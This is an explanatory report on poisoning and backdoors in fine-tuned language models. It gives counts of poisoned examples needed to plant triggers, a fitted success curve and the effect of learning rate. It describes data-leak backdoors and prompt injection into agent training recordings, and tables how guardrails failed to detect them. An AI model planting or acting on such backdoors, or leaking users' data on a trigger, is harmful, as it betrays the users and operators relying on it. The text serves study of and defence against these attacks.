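# Fine-tuning on unvetted data, and whether RLHF removes poisoned or backdoored behaviour

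## What poisoned data, backdoors and safety training are

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. An organisation that wants its own assistant usually adapts a model that another developer has already trained, called the base model, using examples of the work it wants the assistant to do. Those examples often come from sources that nobody has checked closely, and some of them can make the model behave badly. People usually count on safety training to correct this. Safety training is any training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and behave well, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers have spent several years testing whether such training removes bad behaviour or only hides it.

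Suppose a company that sells accounting software wants to train an assistant for its customers. It gathers 10,000 example conversations from contractors, a public dataset and the logs of its old chatbot. In 40 of them, the customer's message contains a certain phrase and the answer tells the customer to switch off two-step login. Nobody reads all 10,000. After training, the assistant handles ordinary questions well and passes the company's tests, none of which contain the phrase. But when a customer types the phrase, the assistant tells them to switch off two-step login.

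Those 40 conversations are poisoned data, meaning training examples that someone placed or altered to make the model behave badly. They taught the model a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the phrase, but it can also be a single word, a file path or a situation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, uses much the same vocabulary and adds that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would notice. However, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used file paths that are generally uncommon but turn up unprompted on the machines of the organisation under attack.

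A backdoor is a conditional rule that a model has learned, not malware. The rule is spread through the model's weights, the large tables of numbers that determine its answers and hold everything else it has learned. Microsoft distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with its code, which is what ordinary malware scanners look for. A backdoored model may contain no malicious code.

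### The stages of training

A modern chat model has usually been through several kinds of training before a company like this one gets hold of it.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text, much of it scraped from the web. This gives it language, facts and most of its abilities, including some its developer doesn't want it to have. A pretrained model is not yet a dependable assistant, because it continues text and may follow a question with another question.

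In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce example answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write each example as a system prompt *s* (the developer's standing instructions), a user message *u* and a target answer *a*. If θ stands for the model's current weights, training looks for the change Δθ that makes this sum, taken over all the examples, as small as possible:

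Σ −log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the target answer. SFT mostly changes the form of the model's output, so that it answers in the expected style and layout. But the sum has no term for whether an answer is good, so the 40 poisoned conversations enter it in the same way as the other 9,960. They may even count for more at the start, because an answer that the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one at probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

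RLHF trains a model on human judgements of answers, rather than on example answers to imitate. As SPY Lab's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* describes it, people pick the better of two answers to a prompt, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices as a numerical score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. SPY Lab also counts the preceding SFT as part of RLHF, though many writers list it separately. RLHF changes which of its possible answers the model tends to give, and so how helpful it is, what tone it takes and when it refuses. Because the model is trained on answers it produces itself, a backdoor can be hard to remove this way. If a prompt lacks the trigger, the planted behaviour is unlikely to appear and be penalised.

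Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons as RLHF but skips the reward model. It directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and changes roughly the same things as RLHF. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this part of training, Verma (2026) groups both methods under "taste".

Task-reward reinforcement learning uses a program instead of a human to judge whether the model has succeeded at a task, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Training reinforces the attempts that succeed, which makes the model better at solving problems, often over many steps. The algorithms resemble those of RLHF, but this is not safety training, because the program rewards code for passing the tests regardless of what else the code does.

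Not every model goes through all of these stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, lists pretraining, two further stages on text, then SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives about 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. That sequence includes no RLHF in the strict sense. People use the term loosely for any training on preferences, so it helps to check which method a particular model had.

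The order of the training stages matters more than their labels. The accounting company trains on its own 10,000 examples after the base model has had its safety training, so the developer's RLHF cannot have removed the effects of the 40 poisoned conversations. Safety training could remove those effects only if the company ran more of it afterwards. When the poison is in the pretraining text, as in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, every later training stage could remove its effects.

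### Three kinds of harm

Unvetted data can damage a model in ways that look quite different from outside, and a backdoor is only one of them.

The simplest harm is the loss of refusals. The fine-tuned model helps with requests that the base model declined, such as forging an invoice. There is no trigger, and there may be no attacker. Qi and colleagues tried three sorts of data: openly harmful examples, examples that contained nothing toxic but pushed the model towards obedience, and ordinary instruction datasets that companies use every day. All three weakened refusals, the ordinary datasets least. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw refusals collapse in some models after as few as 100 harmless examples. The accounting company's model could therefore lose its refusals through training on the 9,960 conversations that nobody poisoned. Unvetted data can do this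 harm without being poisoned, and a search for malicious examples would find nothing wrong with those conversations. But the loss is easy to detect by giving the model a list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

A backdoor is hard to see because the behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger. Khilar (2026) gives a small example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. A model is trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, a short phrase comes before the question and the target answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. The trained model therefore corrects users' mistakes unless the phrase is present, in which case it agrees with them. To find this by testing, one would have to guess the phrase. The main model in that study has a vocabulary of 49,152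 tokens, which allows about 2.4 billion two-token phrases, and triggers can be longer. Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, which makes the search somewhat easier.

The third possibility is that the model's general character changes. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on subjects that the data never touched, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The standard example is a model fine-tuned on programming answers with security holes. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, and it responded to a remark about being bored with a suggestion involving expired medicines. The problem affects the whole assistant, so ordinary conversation is enough to reveal it.

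Backdoors are usually planted deliberately, but a company can end up with something very like one without anyone attacking it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, distinguish misalignment that shows everywhere from misalignment that shows only when a prompt resembles the bad training data. They mixed fish recipes containing poisonous ingredients into a larger set of harmless recipes. The resulting model misbehaved on questions about fishing trips and the maritime trade but not on the ordinary versions of the same questions. The subject matter of the bad examples had become a trigger, although nobody had chosen it as one. The line between a backdoor and a change of character is therefore blurrier than the definitions suggest.

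### Measuring a backdoor

Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If the accounting company writes 200 test questions containing the phrase and the assistant gives the bad login advice on 170 of them, the rate is 85%. The false-trigger rate is the share of clean inputs, those without the trigger, on which the model shows the same behaviour. If the assistant gives the bad advice on 2 of 1,000 ordinary questions, the rate is 0.2%. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a false-trigger rate close to zero, because every misfire is a chance for someone to notice the backdoor.

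Papers report false triggers under different names. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) uses "accidental trigger rate" for the average toxicity score of answers to clean prompts. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report the complement, the share of clean inputs on which the model behaves properly. They also test phrases that resemble the trigger without matching it, which shows how precise the backdoor is. False-trigger rates can be tiny. Hu and colleagues found no false triggers on a standard set of clean prompts and a rate of at most 0.06%, or six answers in 10,000, on trigger-free copies of their attack prompts. A company that tests only with everyday questions measures only this rate, which would be low for a well-made backdoor.

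An attack success rate also needs a baseline. One of the models in He and colleagues' study learned to follow planted hints to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. After this training, it switched to the wrong option on 70% of the questions it could otherwise answer, up from 26% before. Guo and colleagues use the term differently, for the share of harmful requests that a model answers with no trigger present. This measures lost refusals, so the same attack success rate can refer to different faults in different papers.

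### Removal, suppression and dormancy

Suppose the accounting company does find the phrase, runs a round of RLHF, and sees the attack success rate fall from 85% to 5%. It is tempting to call the backdoor removed. The result is compatible with some quite different states of the model:

- Removal: the model can no longer produce the planted behaviour.
- Suppression: the model produces it less often.
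- Dormancy: the behaviour is absent only from the inputs that someone tested.

This is an example of suppression. It removes most of the harm for customers who use the phrase by accident, but an attacker who knows the phrase can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 32 attempts will produce at least one success about 81% of the time.

The bad behaviour was dormant in the company's tests before it knew about the phrase. If the company had asked the assistant 500 everyday questions and seen no bad advice, it could have concluded with 95% confidence that the rate of bad advice on such questions was below roughly 0.6%. It would have learned nothing about questions containing the phrase, however many more everyday ones it asked. Safety training can also cause dormancy. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned model further on good conversations, it appeared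 well behaved on the standard questions but still misbehaved on prompts that looked like code.

Removal is the hardest of these to establish, because it is a claim about everything the model could do. The one straightforward way to achieve it is to retrain the model from scratch, or from a saved earlier version, without the offending data. Vassilev and colleagues call this exact unlearning. The accounting company could fine-tune its base model again on the 9,960 good conversations, if it knows which 40 to leave out and the base model was clean. Otherwise, it has to infer removal from evidence, and the most informative evidence comes from training the model further to see whether the behaviour returns.

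If the further training in that test uses examples of the bad behaviour, the model may simply be learning it afresh. More generally, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) notes that when fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability, it is not always clear whether the ability was there all along. It helps to compare the model with one that never had the backdoor. If the behaviour comes back much faster than a fresh model can learn it, it was probably never gone. Retraining on harmless data is a sharper test. He and colleagues retrain their repaired models both on the original bad examples and on unrelated reasoning problems. If the cheating returns after the reasoning problems, the model cannot have learned it from them.

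There is reason to expect that safety training usually suppresses behaviour rather than removing it. It rewards a model for declining or answering well, which does not require the model to lose the response it would otherwise have given. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) contrasts safety training with unlearning methods, which at least aim to erase the influence of particular data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports the view that safety fine-tuning is often a "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Guo and colleagues found that good behaviour can also be suppressed without being removed. In models that had stopped refusing, the internal signal for refusing was still present but overridden near the output, and a few safety examples were enough to restore refusals.

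## Where poison can enter, and why companies are often more exposed than frontier developers

A company that fine-tunes a model takes in material from at least six places: the base model it downloads, public datasets, contractors' work, its own users, recordings of AI agents at work, and text that other models wrote. Different people could tamper with each of these, and the company can inspect some much better than others. Frontier developers, the few organisations that build the most capable models, use most of the same sources. There are good reasons to think ordinary companies are still more exposed, though this is mostly inferred from their circumstances.

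### The downloaded base model

Developers commonly build on somebody else's weights. Composer 2, a model from the programming tool Cursor, starts from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Cursor then gave it more pretraining, a short round of SFT and a large amount of reinforcement learning on agent tasks. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites Cursor as an example of a developer that controls the later training but starts from another party's weights.

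On 20 November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report that found American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner Anysphere, the committees' examples, used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

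Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. None of this is evidence that the models contain poison. The investigation described in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) covered the models' data and training, but its concern is with China in particular, and a company that downloads American weights has the same technical problem.

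The developer of a base model could plant a backdoor in it, as could an intruder in the developer's systems or anyone who uploads an altered copy to a public repository. The company that downloads the model gets billions of numbers and, usually, a model card, a short description written by whoever published the model. It may have nobody to ask for more information. Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them.

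A company can at least check that it received the right file. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends checksums as the defence against an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it for the legitimate one. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. It catches a swap that happened after publication, but if the developer itself poisoned the model, the checksum will still match. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, likewise says that model cards, signatures and other records of origin improve transparency without establishing that a model behaves safely.

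An attacker can also plant a backdoor without any training, by editing a model's weights directly. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how researchers did this to a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which a stolen account or a breach of the storage system could provide. This exposes models that a company built itself as well as ones it downloaded (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique. Its researchers also found that frontier AI agents could spot the edits when asked to look, but that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison.

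### Data from people

Anyone who can contribute to a public dataset can poison it. A company using the dataset can read every example but often doesn't know who wrote it, and if the dataset was assembled from other datasets, that information may have been lost in earlier copying. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

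Contractors write example answers or choose the better of two. A dishonest contractor could slip in bad examples, and someone could take the job just to do so. The company knows who delivered which batch, so it can audit suppliers and trace any problem it finds. Intent is harder to judge, because a careless answer about login settings looks much like a malicious one, and a record that someone preferred answer A to answer B provides even less evidence of intent.

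Users are the easiest group for an attacker to join. If a company trains on its chat logs, anyone with an account can write part of the training data without access to the company's internal systems. *AI Integrity* describes how attackers could coax undesirable answers out of a chatbot and then give them a "thumbs up", so that later training reinforces them. The company can see which account cast each vote and may notice many similar votes arriving together, but a single malicious vote looks the same as an honest one.

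### Data from machines

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by clicking on web pages or looking up orders. A company can train one cheaply by having a stronger model, the teacher, carry out thousands of tasks. It then fine-tunes a smaller student model on recordings of what the teacher saw and did at each step.

Anyone who controls a page or tool that the teacher uses can exploit this by placing instructions there for the teacher to follow, which is called prompt injection. If the teacher obeys, the recording shows an agent reading the attacker's text and doing what the attacker wanted, and the student learns from it. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the training data. The company can find the text in its recordings, because they contain what the agent read, but an employee who opened the same page in a browser might see nothing unusual.

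Other model-generated text is open to tampering by anyone who controls the generating model or the material it reads. The company fine-tuning on that text sees only the text and perhaps the prompts. A backdoor in the generating model may not pass into its output, because the planted behaviour should rarely appear unless a prompt contains the trigger. Other faults, such as a general tendency to give bad security advice, can pass into the output without a trigger.

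### *Malice in Agentland*

The most direct test of these routes for agents comes from Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, a study from the software company ServiceNow and several Canadian institutions that its researchers later revised. They tried three attacks, which they call threat models:

- Direct data poisoning: the attacker poses as a data provider and supplies recordings in which a trigger precedes a harmful action.
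- A backdoored base model: the attacker publishes a model with the backdoor already in it, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- Environment poisoning: the attacker plants instructions where the teacher agent will read them.

The harmful action was always a data leak, in which the agent responded to the trigger by sending the user's details or objective to an outside server. The researchers measured this on two standard tests. τ-bench simulates customer service, with an agent using tools to look up and change orders or bookings. The researchers used its 115 retail and 25 airline test tasks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on working copies of websites. Attack success was the share of tasks in which the agent leaked the data.

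Direct poisoning took very little data. For τ-bench, the researchers added poisoned recordings to about 4,000 clean ones. Forty had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of about 1%, and 100 gave 97%. On the web tasks, with about 45,000 clean examples, 225 was the smallest number with any effect, and 454 gave 99%. The τ-bench success rate rose so steeply between 80 and 100 recordings that small differences matter when quoting a threshold. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin's summary of the first version, says that poisoning 2% of the recordings gave over 80% success. In the revised τ-bench results, 2% is 80 recordings, which gave a success rate of only about 1%.

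The poisoned agents also got better at their intended tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 23% of the retail tasks before fine-tuning and 35% after training on data with 5% poison. The same model trained only on clean data completed 42%. Boisvert and colleagues describe poisoned models as matching clean ones, which is a little generous here, though the gap is small enough to be partly noise. A company would see a clear improvement over the original model, but it could not see the gap without a clean version for comparison.

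For the second attack, the researchers took models they had trained on heavily poisoned data (50% poisoned for τ-bench and 25% for the web tasks) and fine-tuned them on clean examples, up to 5,000 for τ-bench. Attack success stayed above 90% on τ-bench and at 100% on the web tasks. This is close to a worst case, because the backdoor was unusually strong and only 70 of the clean τ-bench examples came from the airline tasks used in the test. Zhan and colleagues gave programming agents a longer round of clean SFT and saw attack success fall from 100% to 20% in one model and to 7% in a larger one.

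Environment poisoning worked nearly as well as direct poisoning. It produced 200 poisoned recordings for τ-bench, or 5% of the data, and 1,242 for the web tasks, or 2.3%. The web recordings had passed two rounds of checks by other models, one that assigned each session a goal and one that rated whether the session made sense. The trained students followed the planted instructions in 100% of τ-bench tasks and 92% of web tasks. The test used the same instructions that the teacher had encountered. Without the poisoned training, those instructions worked only 17% and 41% of the time, so ordinary prompt injection alone does not explain the results.

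#### How the defences fared

The researchers first ran the training data through four guardrails, models that flag unsafe content. Each cell below gives the percentage of poisoned examples a guardrail caught, followed by the percentage of clean examples it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail | Direct, web | Direct, τ-bench | Environment, web | Environment, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.9 |
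| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

Most of these detectors do no better than flagging examples at random. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean τ-bench data because customer service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers. AprielGuard did well in one case, catching 69% of the environment-poisoned web data with no false alarms. That would still leave nearly 400 poisoned examples, more than the 225 at which the direct attack had begun to work.

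Guardrails monitoring the finished agent also did little to stop attacks. In the direct web attack, with a quarter of the data poisoned, two of them reduced attack success from 100% to 94% and 95%. General-purpose models acting as judges were inconsistent. GPT-5 mini caught every leak on the web tasks with no false alarms, but on τ-bench it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless actions. Agents often have legitimate reasons to send data to a server, so a judge model needs the user's request and the agent's earlier actions as input.

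The last defence, Watch the Weights, subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to find the main directions in which the weights changed. It uses ordinary data to set a normal range for how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with those directions, then flags any input outside that range. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-bench tasks and all of the harmless web tasks, so its catch rate doesn't show that it can tell attacks from harmless tasks. Boisvert and colleagues blame the false alarms on ordinary data that differed too much from the test tasks.

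These failures are weaker evidence about screening built to detect poison, since makers of guardrails mostly design them to catch things like toxic content and jailbreaks. The study also used only SFT, on models of at most 32 billion parameters, in simulated environments where the researchers made sure the trigger appeared. A real attacker would have to get the data into a particular company's training set and later expose its agent to the trigger.

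### Incidents so far

Attackers target the supply chain of AI software. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two November 2026 releases of Microsoft's agent framework, a package for building AI agents, contained a program that stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub. "Poisoned" here refers to malicious code in the package, and no model learned anything from the attack.

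The same is true of an incident in June. According to the security company StepSecurity, an attacker used a contributor's account to add files to one of Microsoft's code repositories, and the files ran automatically when a developer opened the folder in an AI coding tool. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours. Attackers have also targeted data scientists through malicious models on Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, according to a 2024 report by the security firm JFrog that *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) cites.

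These cases show that attackers can get publishing rights at a large, well-defended company. Someone with those rights could alter a dataset or checkpoint as easily as a software package, though the cases don't show that anyone has done so. Criminals probably have good reason to prefer code for now, because stolen credentials are useful at once, whereas a poisoned dataset is useful only after a victim trains on it, deploys the model and exposes it to the trigger. But scanners look for malicious code all the time, while a learned backdoor could go unnoticed in a product for years, so a lack of known cases would be weak evidence of safety.

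### Companies and frontier developers compared

A company's clearest disadvantage is that it cannot see the history of the model it inherits. A frontier developer collected its own pretraining text and ran its own safety training, so it can look up what went into each stage, even though it cannot vouch for every web page. A company that downloads the model has only the model card, which may be misleading if the model is a renamed copy of another one.

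This also limits what the company can compare its model with. A frontier developer can keep checkpoints from every stage and return to one saved before training on a suspect dataset. The company can compare its fine-tuned model with the base model, which helps show what its own data changed, but if the base model was already backdoored, both models have the backdoor. Training a clean twin for comparison need not take much compute. The τ-bench training runs in *Malice in Agentland* took five to six hours on eight GPUs. It is harder to find data and a base model that the company knows are clean.

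Frontier developers probably have far more staff and money for testing than other companies, although this claim rests more on common sense than on measurement. They employ people full-time to attack their own models. The accounting company may have two engineers who fine-tune a model between other projects and test it on accounting questions. Even a large firm has to divide its attention. To check its 25 Chinese model families for backdoors, DoorDash would have to test each one separately.

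The company's fine-tuning usually comes after all the safety training. This order helps somewhat against a backdoor in the base model, because the company's own clean data may weaken it, as happened in the experiments of Zhan and colleagues. The company cannot count on this benefit, which applies only to poison it inherited.

There are also serious reasons to think frontier developers are more exposed. They train on the open web, where anyone can publish, and Souly and colleagues accept earlier research showing that attackers could feasibly alter web data that developers train on. A frontier model is also a far more valuable target, because one successful attack would reach every product built on it, while poisoning the accounting company's data would reach only that company's customers. A model's size doesn't offer much protection either. With 200 poisoned recordings, Boisvert and colleagues'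 attack succeeded 47% of the time in a 3-billion-parameter model and over 99% of the time in models of 7, 14 and 32 billion.

A company's private data may be hard for outsiders to reach. They have no obvious way to get into 10,000 support conversations on an internal server, and may not know that the company is training a model. Souly and colleagues note that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that the feasibility of this is "less well studied". A company that wrote all its own examples and never trained on user logs would have closed off most of the data routes, leaving the base model as its main worry.

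If someone poisons the web text used to train a frontier model, a company that builds on the model may inherit the backdoor, and it then adds the risks of its own data. Its total risk still depends on how often attackers try each route and how often they succeed, and the laboratory studies don't measure either. The claim that companies are at higher risk therefore rests on argument and on demonstrations that the attacks are possible, not on measured incidents. It is uncertain whether poison is more likely to reach a company than a frontier developer. The argument is much stronger that a company is less likely to detect it, because a company has fewer people looking, less to compare its model with and no later stage of training at which to catch the problem.

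## How many poisoned examples are enough

In most experiments on supervised fine-tuning, a few dozen to a few hundred poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor. Adding more clean data usually made little difference, and in one recent set of experiments it made the backdoor stronger. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour, the training settings and the kind of training. An attacker who can only vote on answers for RLHF seems to need far more poisoned data than one who can write examples for supervised fine-tuning.

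### Counts and percentages in pretraining

Earlier research usually measured poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Anthropic calls this unrealistic because larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage implies amounts of poison that would probably never exist. An October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead.

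The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for 72 models in all. They used a simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger, and measured its effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably broken.

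The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. If the attack's success depended on this percentage, the largest model should have been much harder to poison, but it wasn't.

Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they took a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its pretraining on mixtures with between 0.1% and 5% poison. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The main exception was that the model needed more poisoned samples when many of them shared a batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update of its weights. The researchers suspect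 that the model needs a certain number of separate updates containing poison, but they leave this for others to test.

Producing gibberish or German is easy to learn and not much use to an attacker. It remains open whether 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as taking a harmful action as an agent in one particular setting. The pretrained models had also not yet had safety training, so although 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining, the result doesn't show how many it would take for one to remain in a finished assistant.

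### Counts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning typically uses thousands of examples rather than billions of tokens, but the pattern was similar. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Each poisoned example paired a harmful question containing the trigger with a harmful answer. The training set also included an equal number of harmful questions followed by refusals, along with ordinary instructions. When the researchers raised the total from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate hardly changed.

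The result was similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, though it needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. They could not tell why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models.

These backdoors were also fairly precise. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of the triggered harmful requests. It behaved properly on every request without the trigger and on 93% of requests containing a phrase similar to the trigger.

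The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. OpenAI's service lets customers scale it with a multiplier. In a 1,000-example dataset for the German backdoor, passing 80% success took 20 poisoned examples at a multiplier of 16 and 90 at a multiplier of 1. Each example changes the model less at a low learning rate, so the attacker needs more of them. But the company's own examples change it less too, so lowering the rate to defend against poisoning also weakens the training the company wants.

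The position of the poison in the training run also matters. In the Llama experiments, poison worked best when it was spread evenly among the clean examples. When it all came at the end and the learning rate was constant, 100 or more poisoned examples still worked well, but 20 did not. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, poison at the end did very little, because the last updates were tiny. The results for poison at the start are harder to interpret, because Souly and colleagues write in one place that 20 examples were sufficient and in another that early poison was mostly ineffective. Enough clean training afterwards did weaken it. The evenly spread case is the relevant one for most companies, since developers normally shuffle their data and an outside attacker rarely controls the order.

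### A fitted curve

To summarise their results, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a simple equation that matches a set of measurements. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, it produced

success = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

where n is the total number of training examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. With no poison, the exponent 0.9^b is 1 and success is 2/n, which is close to zero. Every extra poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9, and as the exponent shrinks towards zero, success climbs towards 100%.

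Take 50 poisoned examples. The exponent is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. For a dataset of 1,000, success is 0.002 raised to that power, which is about 97%. For 10,000 examples it is 96%, and for 100,000 it is 95%. The share of poison has fallen from 5% to 0.05%, and the attacker has lost two percentage points. The number of poisoned examples has a much larger effect:

| Training examples (n) | b = 10 | b = 20 | b = 30 | b = 40 | b = 50 |
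|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 47% | 77% | 91% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 36% | 70% | 88% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 27% | 63% | 85% | 95% |

According to the curve, if the dataset is 100 times larger, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. The accounting company's 40 poisoned conversations out of 10,000 would give a success rate of 88%. If the company had collected ten times as many clean conversations, the rate would have fallen only to about 85%, and the 40 poisoned ones would have been much harder to find.

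This curve was fitted to one simple backdoor in one model, so it may not hold for others. Its average error was under one percentage point, but many of the data points come from only two or three training runs, and some of those for 100,000 examples come from a single run. Souly and colleagues warn that adding or dropping a few measurements, or letting the program use different mathematical operations, can change the equation. They report that the attack passed 80% success at all three dataset sizes with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The curve already gives 95% or more at 50, so it may slightly overestimate the attack's success. It also applies to only one learning rate, and the experiments with the multiplier show how much the learning rate matters.

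A similar equation for the Llama backdoor levels off at 86%. At 20 poisoned examples in 10,000, it gives about 55%, compared with 36% for the German one, so even two simple backdoors have different thresholds. The web agents in the ServiceNow study needed several hundred poisoned recordings. A company can reasonably conclude that having less than 1% bad data is no reassurance, but it can't get a safe number from the table.

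### Larger models

In the pretraining experiments, larger models were about as easy to poison as small ones despite having seen far more clean text. This suggests that size itself may make a model learn faster from poisoned data. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* by holding the dataset constant and changing the model. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, each containing at most 100 poisoned examples (2%).

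The researchers used three kinds of poisoned data. The first was helpful answers to harmful requests, mixed in with passages from books. The second was articles slanted against one politician, to simulate a company unknowingly training on a biased selection of news. The third was code examples that trained in a backdoor, so that the model wrote safe code if the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code if it gave the next. After each pass through the data, the researchers measured how much worse the model behaved than before fine-tuning.

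Larger models generally picked up the bad behaviour faster. The evidence on the code backdoor suggested the same trend, but Bowen and colleagues call it inconclusive. In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models seemed to learn the behaviour less. Bowen and colleagues suggest studying Gemma 2 for ways to protect large models, though an exception in one family out of eight could have many causes.

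The researchers also fine-tuned four of OpenAI's models through its public service. All four learned harmful behaviour from the poisoned question-and-answer data. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's checks detected this after training and disabled the resulting models. A company that fine-tunes downloaded weights has no such checks unless it adds its own.

All of this work used models from 2024, which much more capable ones have since replaced, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. Some newer evidence supports their general direction. A 2026 study of models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters also found the larger ones more susceptible to poisoned pretraining data, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026).

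The most likely explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn almost anything. People who fine-tune models rely on this to teach a new task with a small dataset, and an attacker benefits in the same way. Souly and colleagues think it may also explain why the number of poisoned examples needed in pretraining is nearly constant, because larger models learn quickly enough to offset any dilution from the extra clean text. Most of their experiments changed model size and dataset size together, so they cannot fully separate the two effects.

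### When clean data makes the poison work

Clean data can sometimes help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect of its own can create a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind.

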